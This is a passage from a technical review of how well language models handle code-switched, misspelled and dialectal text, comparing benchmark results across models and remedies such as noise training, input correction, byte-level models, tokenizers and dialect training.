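They used four methods. One translated half of the words, chosen at random, each on its own. Another translated key phrases. A third used a parser to find a complete grammatical unit, such as "to the hospital", and translated it as a whole. In the fourth, a language model wrote the mixed sentence itself. The table gives F1 scores for models without fine-tuning:

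| Model | Romanian only | Random words | Key phrases | Grammatical units | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 31.1 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.3 | 49.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 | 56.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 65.6 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 66.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Random mixing lowered Gemma 3 27B's score by 18.8 points, the largest drop in the study. When grammatical units were replaced, none of the three newest models in the table lost a full point, and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.2 points higher than on plain Romanian.

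Some of Gemma 3's drop in performance seems to come from treating odd language as a sign of satire rather than from failing to understand the words. It wrongly labeled 76% of the regular sentences satirical in plain Romanian and 98% after random mixing. GPT-5 mini instead missed more satirical sentences, 40% after random mixing compared with 28% before, but it mislabeled regular sentences no more often.

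### How much of a drop comes from unnatural sentences?

In the Romanian results, models seem to fail mainly on mixtures that people would not produce. Four annotators checked 715 of the sentences and kept 391. They kept fewer than 20% of the sentences with random replacements, but more than 60% of those with translated grammatical units.

However, random replacement also changed many more words. Its average CMI was between 36 and 41, depending on the language, compared with 19 to 25 for grammatical units. The mixed posts in LinCE average 21 to 28, so random replacement probably mixes languages much more heavily than people do on social media. Some of the performance loss it causes must come from this heavier mixing, and some from mistranslations, because each word was translated without context.

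Switching key phrases is a fairer comparison, because its mixing index of 16 to 27 is close to that of switching grammatical units. It still lowered all five models' scores more than switching grammatical units did. The difference was 4.1 points for GPT-4.1 mini but at most 1.4 for the three newest models. Respecting the grammar therefore helped, but only slightly for recent models.

Whether people accept a sentence does not reliably predict how well models handle it. The annotators also accepted most of the sentences that a language model had written, and these had about the same CMI as the sentences with grammatical units. But the model-written sentences lowered Gemma 3 27B's score by 15.7 points, compared with 8.0 for the sentences with grammatical units, and GPT-4.1 mini's by 7.0, compared with 2.5.

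The other two studies found similar results. Mohamed and colleagues repeated their English experiment with about 20% of words replaced at random, ignoring grammar. Average accuracy across all eight models and four languages fell from 60.5% to 55.5%, compared with 54.9% for carefully placed nouns. The random replacements may have damaged less of the meaning because they included words like "the" and "of", while nouns carry much of a question's content. In Winata and colleagues' study, models scored 14.9 on the questions with English grammar, which people found least natural, and 14.4 on those people found most natural.

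Unnatural mixed-language sentences can make a model's performance drop look larger or smaller than it would be on real text. Too many foreign words or bad translations exaggerate the drop, while English sentence structure that is easier for the model but less natural for speakers understates it.

The mixed sentences that the Romanian annotators accepted, which came from 50 originals, offer a rough check. Gemma 4 31B scored 63.1 on the originals in plain Romanian and 61.8 on the accepted mixtures. GPT-5 mini fell from 60.1 to 59.6, and GPT-6 Luna fell from 63.9 to 58.1. Smădu and colleagues note that strong models did 6 to 10 points worse on these mixtures than on the full mixed test, and they suspect that the models were reacting to patterns in the synthetic text. For Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5 mini, a simpler explanation is that the 50 originals were hard, since both models did almost as badly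 on them unmixed. Satire also makes up 56% of the accepted mixtures but 74% of the originals, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Script and spelling in real messages

Even a grammatical mixture can differ from real bilingual writing in its spelling. Aguilar and colleagues point out that Hindi and Nepali speakers usually switch to Latin letters when they mix in English, and that there is no standard spelling for the result. Writers spell by sound, so the Hindi word for "not" may appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi". Dictionaries and training text in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi and Nepali, are then of little direct use. Such messages combine code-switching with the irregular spelling that also causes trouble in a single language.

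Khanuja and colleagues dealt with this by using a program to convert the Hindi words back into Devanagari. They suggest that models may have done worse on Hindi-English than on Spanish-English partly because of errors in this step and unstandardised spelling, and partly because Hindi and English differ in word order.

People can also switch within a word. Spanish-English bilinguals conjugate English verbs by Spanish rules, as in "texteo" ("I text"), and speakers of Egyptian Arabic may add endings from one variety to nouns from another. Methods that replace whole words with dictionary forms don't produce these mixed words.

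Winata and colleagues tested the same questions in both scripts, and neither script was consistently easier for the models. In Bengali, GPT-OSS 120B scored 23.6 in the original script and 19.3 in Latin letters, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 15.8 and 17.4. GPT-4.1's score hardly changed. However, GPT-5.2 converted the questions to Latin letters, and a single model is likely to spell words more consistently than many people typing on their phones. The annotators described Latin letters as the usual choice for informal Hindi-English, so a test only in Devanagari would leave out much of what people write.

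## Did pretraining and scale reduce the drops?

Newer and larger models usually score higher on noisy text than the models before them. They often lose fewer points too, but their error ratios are usually no lower. Pretraining clearly made models more robust to text from unfamiliar sources, but the evidence that it helped with typos is weaker. Longer reasoning has not removed the drop, and in one small test it made the drop larger.

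### Three meanings of "more robust"

The claim that models have become more robust can mean that they score higher on noisy text, that their absolute drop is smaller, or that their error ratio is smaller. The first can be true when the other two are false. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) put typos into six multiple-choice tests and averaged the scores. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, fell from 43.5% to 34.2%, and GPT-5 fell from 74.0% to 64.7%. GPT-5 did far better on the misspelled questions, but both models lost 9.3 points. GPT-5 also had the higher error ratio, since typos multiplied its error rate by 1.36, compared with 1.16 for Llama.

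These figures don't prove that GPT-5 reads misspelled text as badly as the small model. Suppose typos make 10 questions in 100 unanswerable for any reader. A model that gets 50 right without typos loses about 5, so its errors rise from 50 to 55. A model that gets 90 right loses about 9, so its errors almost double, from 10 to 19. Both read typos equally well, but the stronger model had more right answers to lose. A stronger model can therefore read typos somewhat better even if its drop is the same, and its error ratio can be higher even if it reads them no worse.

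### Pretraining and unfamiliar sources

The main early evidence in favour of pretraining comes from Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues' *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020). They compared thirteen models on seven datasets, training each model on one kind of text and testing it on another. For example, they trained a model to judge sentiment in short reviews by film critics and tested it on long reviews by ordinary viewers, or the reverse. Other tests changed the cuisine in restaurant reviews, the product type in Amazon reviews, or the newspaper a reading passage came from.

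BERT and four related pretrained models often had much smaller gaps between familiar and unfamiliar text than older models did. The older models either counted words or combined ready-made word vectors, for instance with an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. In a sentence similarity test, an LSTM's score fell by more than 35% when the image and video captions came from a different source, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. After training on transcribed telephone calls, BERT scored 81.4% on other calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

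The larger versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a more compact relative, had performance drops about as large as the smaller versions did. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, sometimes did worse on unfamiliar text.

RoBERTa was more robust than the large BERT, which Hendrycks and colleagues link to RoBERTa's larger and more diverse pretraining data. The amount of data cannot fully explain the advantage of pretrained models over older ones, because one set of word vectors used in the older models was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion.

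These shifts were all in genre, topic or source. Some of the reviews surely contained typos, but nobody varied the spelling or dialect, so the results don't show how well the models handled either. When Moradi and Samwald tested typos directly a year later, RoBERTa lost about as many points as BERT, so the additional data that helped with unfamiliar topics apparently didn't help with misspelled words. More data can help when it resembles the test text, as with the RoBERTa model that improved on tweets after further training on tweets.

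### Do larger models lose less?

Romanou and colleagues tested several sizes of the same open models, which makes their results more informative about scale than a comparison between unrelated models. Each word in a question had a 50% chance of receiving a typo, far more than in ordinary typing, although the program left equations alone. These are the averages over the six tests, without worked examples in the prompt:

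| Model | Standard text | With typos | Absolute drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 points | 1.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 points | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 points | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 7.1 points | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 points | 1.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 points | 1.20 |

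In both open families, the largest model lost about 2 points less than the smallest, but its error ratio was slightly higher. When the prompt included worked examples, Qwen3 32B lost more points than Qwen3 4B (18.3 versus 9.0).

GPT-5's result is weak evidence of how the model performs in normal use. The researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, and it scored lower on the correctly spelled questions than Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model. Its average drop is also uncertain, because the drop varied widely across the six tests. Resampling the tests gives a range of 4 to 17 points.

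Claude Opus 4.5 lost the fewest points of all the models, but Romanou and colleagues describe its losses from changes to words as comparable to those of open models. Their summary uses the most harmful of six such changes for each model. For Claude, that was inserting extra spaces, which lowered its score by 6.5 points. Some other changes lowered scores more than typos did. For example, adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points. The paper's abstract reports a "∼21%" drop, but that figure doesn't describe typos in these tests.

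The researchers also measured how often a model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. If p is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly, the brittleness score is

brittleness = P / (P + D),

where P is the average of p × (1 − p) over all questions and D is the variance of p between questions. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to P, while one that it gets right half the time adds the most. In most of the open models, large or small, the score was about one half. The commercial models scored lower, but still above one quarter. The score covers every kind of change in the study, including paraphrases and added punctuation. It also counts any random variation in a model's answers as brittleness, because the researchers ran each version only once.

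The clearest evidence that size helps comes from French. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six open models on 3,360 questions from seven kinds of task. They left out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), removed accents ("ecole" for "école") or replaced letters with neighbouring ones on a French keyboard. At the higher of two noise levels, they changed about 5% of words when leaving out apostrophes and 10% for each of the other two edits. They never changed numbers.

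| Model | Standard text | Altered text | Absolute drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74.0% | 72.2% | 1.8 points | 1.07 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.4% | 77.1% | 1.3 points | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.7% | 80.0% | 0.7 points | 1.04 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4% | 61.1% | 1.3 points | 1.04 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.9% | 74.7% | 1.2 points | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.7% | 78.0% | 0.6 points | 1.03 |

The absolute drop shrank as model size increased in both families, and so did the error ratio for Qwen3. But the effects were small, and only the losses of the two smaller Qwen3 models were statistically significant. Larger models were no better at keeping their stated probabilities accurate on the altered text.

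Other comparisons found no such pattern. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) put typos into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions and tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy dropped the most, by 10.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B's dropped by a similar amount. On MUSR, a reasoning test, accuracy dropped by 9.8% for the largest model, Phi-4, but improved slightly for the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B.

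Kodavali and Singh suspect that typos hurt the Phi models' scores because the models were trained on synthetic and filtered text, which contains few typos. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A small model's steady score is also not always a sign of robustness. Both versions of Gemma 2 2B scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten answer choices, after typos were added. Typos don't make a question easier to read, so the scores probably reflect a good deal of chance. The study included no model with more than 14 billion weights.

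Korean is another exception. Its letters combine into syllable blocks, so a typist can put the right letters in the wrong order within a block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such swaps lowered accuracy more for EXAONE 7.8B, a model with extra training in Korean, than for its 2.4B version.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a small drop among models of similar size. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested how well 41 small open models identified what users wanted from requests such as "Set an alarm for 7am". Mistral 7B Instruct was the most accurate overall, but Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had the smallest drop from typos. They tried only one random set of typos, so the ranking might change with a different set.

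Whether larger models seem more robust can depend on how the drop is measured. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on questions about correctly spelled passages split into unusual tokens. Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B each lost about 7 points, but the relative drop was 14.7% for the 4B model and 10.8% for the 14B model because they started at 47.6 and 65.3. The measure also mattered for code-switching, where Llama 70B lost fewer points than Llama 3B but had about the same error ratio.

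### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to work out what a misspelled word should be. Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 either to answer directly or to reason step by step, and tested it on text with typos, missing common words and extra spaces. Its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2% when it answered directly and from 93.0% to 90.6% when it reasoned, so reasoning reduced the drop from 2.8 points to 2.4. The ratio of the error rate on noisy text to that on clean text barely changed, from 1.35 to 1.34.

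These scores are higher than Claude's 78.6% in the main results partly because the researchers excluded questions where they could not extract an answer from the model's output. Some of the drop in the main results may therefore come from badly formatted answers rather than misreading.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that reasoning could even make the drop worse. They changed one letter in 10% of the words, either hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. The four tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical problems), HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows average accuracy, with the error ratio for neighbouring keys:

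| Model | Standard text | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Error ratio, neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% | 2.6 |

GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points to neighbouring-key errors without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. The open models answered 1,000 questions per test in each of three runs, but the GPT models answered only 100 per test. Each GPT score is based on 400 answers, so chance alone could move it by about 4 points in either direction. The 5.7-point gap between GPT-5.4's scores with and without reasoning on text with these errors is therefore suggestive at best. The effect of reasoning also differed between tests, increasing the loss from 6 to 23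 points on HellaSwag but halving it from 16 to 8 on PIQA.

The mathematics results have a more basic problem, because the typos could fall in numbers. If a program turns "15" into "51", a model that correctly solves the altered problem still receives no credit. Such a change is not label-preserving, and reasoning can't recover the original number. Zhu and colleagues found that, among problems the four open models had solved in their original form, letter swaps made 77% of the answers wrong when a swap fell in a number, compared with 33% when none did. Damaged numbers therefore explain part of the drop in mathematics, but misspelled words also caused errors.

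A second experiment supports the idea that typos do the most damage when the rest of the text doesn't supply the misspelled information. The researchers took mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and misspelled either that sentence or the part needed for the solution. Typos in the needed part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, and typos in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5. A model can often guess a misspelled word from the words around it, but a quantity is harder to recover because it usually appears only once.

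Step-by-step reasoning can increase a drop simply by making the model better at the task. When GPT-4o answered the mathematics problems directly, it solved 42% in their original form and 40% with swapped letters. When it reasoned step by step, it solved 90% and 70%. The drop grew from 2 points to 20 and the error ratio from about 1.0 to 3.0, even though the model solved far more of the problems with swapped letters.

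Scale had a similar effect on these problems. Swapped letters lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.8% to 42.0%, and that of the newer Llama 3.3 70B from 92% to 79% on a sample of 100 problems. The larger model lost less than half as many points, but its error rate rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.9 for the smaller model.

Evidence beyond typos also suggests that reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The reasoning model o1-preview still lost accuracy when the ReDial problems were written in AAE. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested models that use software tools, with noise in the users' requests and in the tools' output. Reasoning models were less robust than others in most scenarios, and their written steps often contained made-up explanations for the noise, as if it were meaningful. However, this kind of noise differs from misspelled words.

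### Why do some tests find a loss of one point and others fifteen?

In some recent results, the drops look much smaller. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited decision models, which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. When asked to identify what people wanted from a voice assistant, Jev 1.13, a commercial model whose design is secret, labelled 96.1% of English requests correctly as written and 94.7% with typos in 10% of the words. In Portuguese, its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.9%.

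The table sets the English result beside some of the others:

| Model and task | Words altered | Standard text | Altered text | Absolute drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, French tasks | 5–10% | 80.7% | 80.0% | 0.7 points | 1.04 |
| Jev 1.13, short requests | 10% | 96.1% | 94.7% | 1.4 points | 1.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, six multiple-choice tests | about 50% | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 points | 1.20 |
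| GPT-5.4, no reasoning, four tests | 10% | 90.8% | 81.5% | 9.3 points | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning, four tests | 10% | 90.5% | 75.8% | 14.7 points | 2.55 |

Within a single study, the number of typos strongly affects accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues raised the share of words with a neighbouring-key error from 5% to 30%, the open models' average accuracy in mathematics fell from 61.9% to 19.1%. But the number of typos does not explain the differences in the table. Claude Opus 4.5 lost fewer points with typos in half the words than GPT-5.4 did with typos in a tenth of them.

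The rules for where typos can appear probably explain more. Yu and colleagues protected numbers and had two language models check that every altered question still had the same answer. People then reviewed a sample and the doubtful cases. Two thirds of their questions had missing apostrophes or accents instead of typos, and these omissions did less harm. Romanou and colleagues protected equations, and an automated judge found that only 5 of 2,400 altered questions had lost essential information. But the judge had the original alongside each altered version, which makes a damaged question easier to understand.

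Damaged numbers cannot explain all the drops in the study by Zhu and colleagues. On PIQA, Qwen3.5 9B fell from 89.2% to 49.4% when 30% of words had a neighbouring-key error, which is no better than guessing between two answers. But in *LANTERN*, no model dropped by more than 10.6% on MMLU, even with typos in half the words. Kodavali and Singh put typos only in the questions, so the answer choices remained readable. PIQA's two choices often differ by only a word or two, so if the choices also had typos, these could have hidden the difference that the model had to judge.

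The task also limits how much typos can hurt performance. The English voice-assistant requests average about 7 words, so at a 10% error rate a typical request has less than one typo, while a 100-word passage would have about ten. A model also needs only a rough understanding of a request such as "open temprature".

Even so, the audit looks less reassuring when judged by the relative rise in errors than by points lost. Jev lost 1.4 points, which raised its error rate from 3.9% to 5.3%, a factor of 1.36. GPT-5's error rate rose by the same factor in *Brittlebench*, where it lost 9.3 points.

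Training for a task can improve one measure of robustness and worsen another, as it did for Laya, an open decision model in the same audit. With typos in 10% of the words, accuracy in English fell from 81.6% to 75.2% for the original version and from 97.3% to 94.9% for a version fine-tuned on the task. Fine-tuning cut the drop from 6.4 points to 2.4 but raised the error ratio (errors with typos divided by errors without) from 1.35 to 1.89. The fine-tuned version is still the better choice because it makes far fewer mistakes with or without typos.

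A loss of one or two points can also matter in practice. Software may act on a model's decision automatically when the model's confidence is above a threshold, and pass other cases to a person. Brom and Weigang repeatedly set such a threshold on clean English requests so that at least 95% of Jev's automatic decisions would be right. The threshold always met that target on clean test requests, but it missed the target in 75% of trials on requests with a mixture of typos, swapped words and missing punctuation, even though Jev's overall accuracy fell by only 1.3 points.

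The reasoning setting is the hardest factor to compare across studies. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, GPT-5.4 with either none or a lot, and Claude Opus 4.5 with or without a request to reason step by step. Each study also used different typos and questions, so only comparisons within one model are informative. Asking for steps slightly helped Claude, while more reasoning may have hurt GPT-5.4.

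GPT-5.4 is also the most recent leading chat model in these typo studies, none of which tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. The Romanian code-switching test included a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, whose performance did not drop when whole grammatical units changed language. Code-switching is a different problem from typos, but this result is a reason not to assume that current models' performance drops as much as GPT-5.4's did.

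## What besides scale makes models more robust?

Developers can train a model on misspelled text, correct the text before the model processes it, have the model process letters instead of larger tokens, or train it on more dialect. The first three reduce the damage from typos, but they slow the model, use more memory or lower accuracy on clean text. They also deal mainly with spelling, not slang or dialect grammar. Training on dialect has had mixed results.

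### Training on misspelled text

When Belinkov and Bisk trained translation systems on noise in 2017, the systems improved only on the kind of error in their training text. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, had more success with a mixture of errors. They applied each of four random edits to 10% of the words in a training sentence and left the other 60% unchanged. The edits were deleting a letter ("whle" for "whale"), inserting one ("wxhale"), replacing one ("whalz") and swapping two neighbours ("wahle"). The errors changed each time a sentence was repeated, so the model could not memorise them.

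The researchers then tested the model on natural errors, taken mostly from Wikipedia's edit history, which it had never seen in training. These are the BLEU scores for translation into English:

| Language | Words misspelled | Trained on clean text | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| German | 10% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 39% | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 0% | 39.6 | 39.9 |
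| French | 13% | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| French | 54% | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Czech | 6% | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Czech | 25% | 16.6 | 18.9 |

At the highest error rates, noise training recovered half the lost score in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. It changed scores on clean text by less than a point. With errors in only 2% or 3% of words, it raised the score by about a point in French and almost nothing in German and Czech, so it helps mainly on text with many mistakes.

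Of the single kinds of edit, deletions helped most, raising the score on the worst German text from 12.5 to 17.4, while replacing letters lowered it slightly. This may explain Belinkov and Bisk's disappointing result of 2017, because their programs never left out letters, although people often do. The full mixture of edits may have worked best partly because it contained more noise, not only because it was more varied. It had errors in 40% of words, compared with 10% for each single kind of edit.

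### Correcting the text first

In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021), Náplava, Popel and colleagues compared noise training with automatic correction of the input. They used collections of corrected texts to measure how often different groups of writers make each kind of mistake, then wrote a program that makes similar mistakes at similar rates. It drops accents, changes capitals, misspells words, and alters endings, punctuation, spacing and word order. Error rates ranged from 4.7% of tokens in essays by native English-speaking students to 22.1% in essays by learners of Czech, with 15.6% in Czech web discussions. The number of errors affected performance far more than the mix of error types.

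Correcting the text first worked better for analysing grammar and finding names, while training on noisy text worked better for translation. Náplava and colleagues had expected this, because translation systems have enough training data to learn the task and the errors together, while the other tasks have little labelled text. Both methods slightly lowered scores on clean text. The error rate at which they began to help was low, at most about 5% of tokens.

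The most realistic test used 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into the translation website Reverso. The researchers had each sentence both as typed and as corrected by hand. The BLEU scores were:

| System | As typed | Corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on clean text, with automatic correction first | 44.1 | 50.4 |
| Trained on noise | 47.0 | 50.5 |

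The users' mistakes lowered the ordinary system's score by 7.6 points. Noise training recovered about half of that loss, and automatic correction about a tenth. A perfect corrector would have recovered all of it, so the problem was the quality of the corrector, which even lowered the score on sentences that were already correct. A newer corrector might do better, though a system built around GPT-4o did no better than an older specialised model at normalising social-media posts.

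### Reading letters or bytes

A third remedy is to build the model's word vectors from letters. In *CharacterBERT*, El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020) replaced BERT's word pieces with a small network that builds one vector for each word from its letters. They tested it on judging whether one medical statement follows from another, with a random typo in 40% of the words. CharacterBERT's F1 score was about 5 points higher than that of a BERT model trained in the same way, while on clean text it led by less than 1 point. When the training text also contained typos, both models did better on the misspelled text and CharacterBERT stayed ahead.

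Pretraining CharacterBERT took 55 hours, compared with 26.5 for BERT. Most of the extra time came from predicting hidden words. BERT can reuse its table of word-piece vectors for this, but CharacterBERT has no such table. Once trained, CharacterBERT was slightly faster than BERT on average because it never splits a word into several pieces.

*ByT5* (2021) compares the byte-level model ByT5 with mT5, a model of the same size that reads word pieces. After fine-tuning on clean text, ByT5 scored 79.7% and mT5 81.1% on the clean version of the inference test XNLI. Both models lost accuracy when the test text was noisy.

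| Change to the test text | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of letters deleted | 18.3 | 11.4 |
| Some letters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 34.4 | 24.4 |

ByT5 lost less accuracy than mT5 under every type of noise tested, but deleting one letter in ten still lowered its score by 11.4 points. ByT5 was also better at answering questions about real tweets. Its lead shrank from 11.3 points for the smallest models to 1.2 for the largest, and the small ByT5 models also led on ordinary edited text, so the spelling of the tweets may explain little of the lead.

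The main drawback of reading bytes is the extra computing time. One mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average, so ByT5 has to process about four times as many tokens for the same text. Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind almost all these models, processes every token separately, which takes about four times as much computing for ByT5. Each layer also compares the tokens with one another in pairs, which takes about 4 × 4 = 16 times as much.

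ByT5 was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5 at classifying pairs of sentences, but about as fast at converting single words into their pronunciation. Pretraining took only a third longer, but this understates the difference in speed. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so ByT5 saw only about a quarter as much text.

### Grouping bytes into words

Newer designs read bytes but avoid most of the extra computing. In the model that Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, describe, a small network turns the bytes of each word into one vector. A large network processes these word vectors, and another small network spells out the next word byte by byte. The computing needed is roughly

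cost = W × L + 2 × (B + W) × S,

where W is the number of words, B the number of bytes, L the number of weights in the large network and S the number in each small one. Suppose a text has 690 words, 1,000 ordinary tokens and 4,600 bytes. The researchers' largest model has 9.2 billion weights in the large network and 55 million in each small one, so the cost is about 6.3 trillion + 0.6 trillion = 6.9 trillion operations. An ordinary model with 7 billion weights needs about 1,000 × 7 billion = 7 trillion. The computing is almost the same, but the new model needs memory for about a third more weights.

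A byte-and-word model and an ordinary model, trained on the same text with equal compute, scored about equally on most clean benchmarks. The byte-and-word model lost less accuracy when the researchers shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the letters in each word. When they put the prompt in capitals, the ordinary model lost three times as much accuracy as the byte-and-word model. Given "The quick brwon", the byte-and-word model continued with "fox jumps over the lazy dog" and the ordinary one with "-out of the 1980s". The byte-and-word design relies on spaces to find words, so it suits English better than Chinese.

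*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduces H-Net, a model that learns where to divide text. It compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes and starts a new group where they differ strongly. The table compares H-Net's performance on HellaSwag with that of an ordinary token model that used the same amount of compute and the same training text. Guessing among HellaSwag's four continuations would score 25%.

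| Test text | Token model | H-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| All capitals | 43.0% | 61.7% |
| Random capitals | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| Letters repeated | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Letters deleted | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 31.6% | 31.1% |

H-Net averaged 40.9% on the altered texts and the token model 32.3%, but most of this lead came from capital letters. On text with deleted letters, the change that most resembles a typo, H-Net led by 4.0 points, slightly less than its 4.2-point lead on clean text. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reports an 8-point average lead on altered HellaSwag questions for another byte-grouping model. That lead may also come mostly from capital letters, because the H-Net tests followed the same procedure.

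Byte models also needed grouping to be competitive. Among smaller models, a plain byte model with the same computing budget as a token model scored 30.7% on the altered texts, almost the same as the token model's 30.9%. Its score dropped less only because it started lower, at 40.5% on clean text compared with the token model's 54.5%. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) still describes byte-level models as less efficient to train than token models and worse in performance.

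A compromise that needs less compute keeps the ordinary tokenizer but builds each token's vector from its bytes, so sequences don't get longer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found that typos changed such a model's next-token prediction less often, but it tested only 110 pairs of prompts on a very small model.

### Fourteen tokenizers in matched models

Like most pairs of models, ByT5 and mT5 differ in more than how they split text. To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion weights each, changing only the tokenizer and keeping the same design and sources of text. They tested the models on simple questions in five languages, which native speakers had rewritten with everyday variations such as typos, missing accents and informal spellings.

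Reading bytes gave only a modest advantage on this test. The model with ByT5's tokenizer had an average relative drop of 22%, the same as three models with ordinary tokenizers. Across all models, the average drop ranged from 17% to 27%. The ByT5-tokenizer model did best of all on English spelling and grammar mistakes, losing 4% compared with an average of 11%. On English typos, scanning errors and spacing errors, it lost 14%, close to the average of 15%.

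The most robust tokenizer, TokenMonster, limits how many ways it can split the same word. For example, many tokenizers have different tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, but TokenMonster has only one. However, its model was the least accurate on the original questions. Another tokenizer, XGLM's, converts decorative Unicode letters to plain ones before splitting the text. Its model lost only 11% on such letters, compared with an average of 53%, but the model can't write them.

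Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size, but their figures support this only weakly. With the same tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights had average drops of 26%, 26% and 22%. The largest model's 4-point improvement is almost as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 13 tokenizers other than TokenMonster.

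### Training on dialect

None of these changes to spelling or tokens teaches a model what "He be walking to school" means. One way to teach this is to add an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a finished model and train only those weights. This takes little compute, and developers can make a separate adapter for each dialect.

*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) cites TADA, a 2023 adapter method that uses SAE sentences and versions of them that a program has converted into a dialect by grammatical rules. Training adjusts the adapter until the model's internal vectors for the two versions are similar, so that a classifier trained on SAE can also handle the dialect. This approach is limited because the dialect text used in training contains only what the rules produce. On the ReDial reasoning problems, most models lost much less performance on rule-made AAE than on AAE written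 by speakers.

Painter and colleagues instead trained whole models on text that people had spoken or written. They continued the pretraining of three open models on about 20 million tokens from 18 national and regional varieties of English, including those of India, Nigeria and Jamaica. They then trained the models on ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows scores on GLUE and on VALUE, its AAE counterpart, before and after both steps:

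| Model | SAE, before | SAE, after | AAE, before | AAE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

The difference between SAE and AAE shrank for all three models, but only Qwen3 clearly improved on AAE. Gemma 3 got worse on both, and its gap narrowed because its SAE score fell further. Qwen3's gain may not come from the dialect text. Its AAE score fell to 50.3 after the extra pretraining and rose only after training on ordinary instructions, and the main results don't include a model trained only on those instructions.

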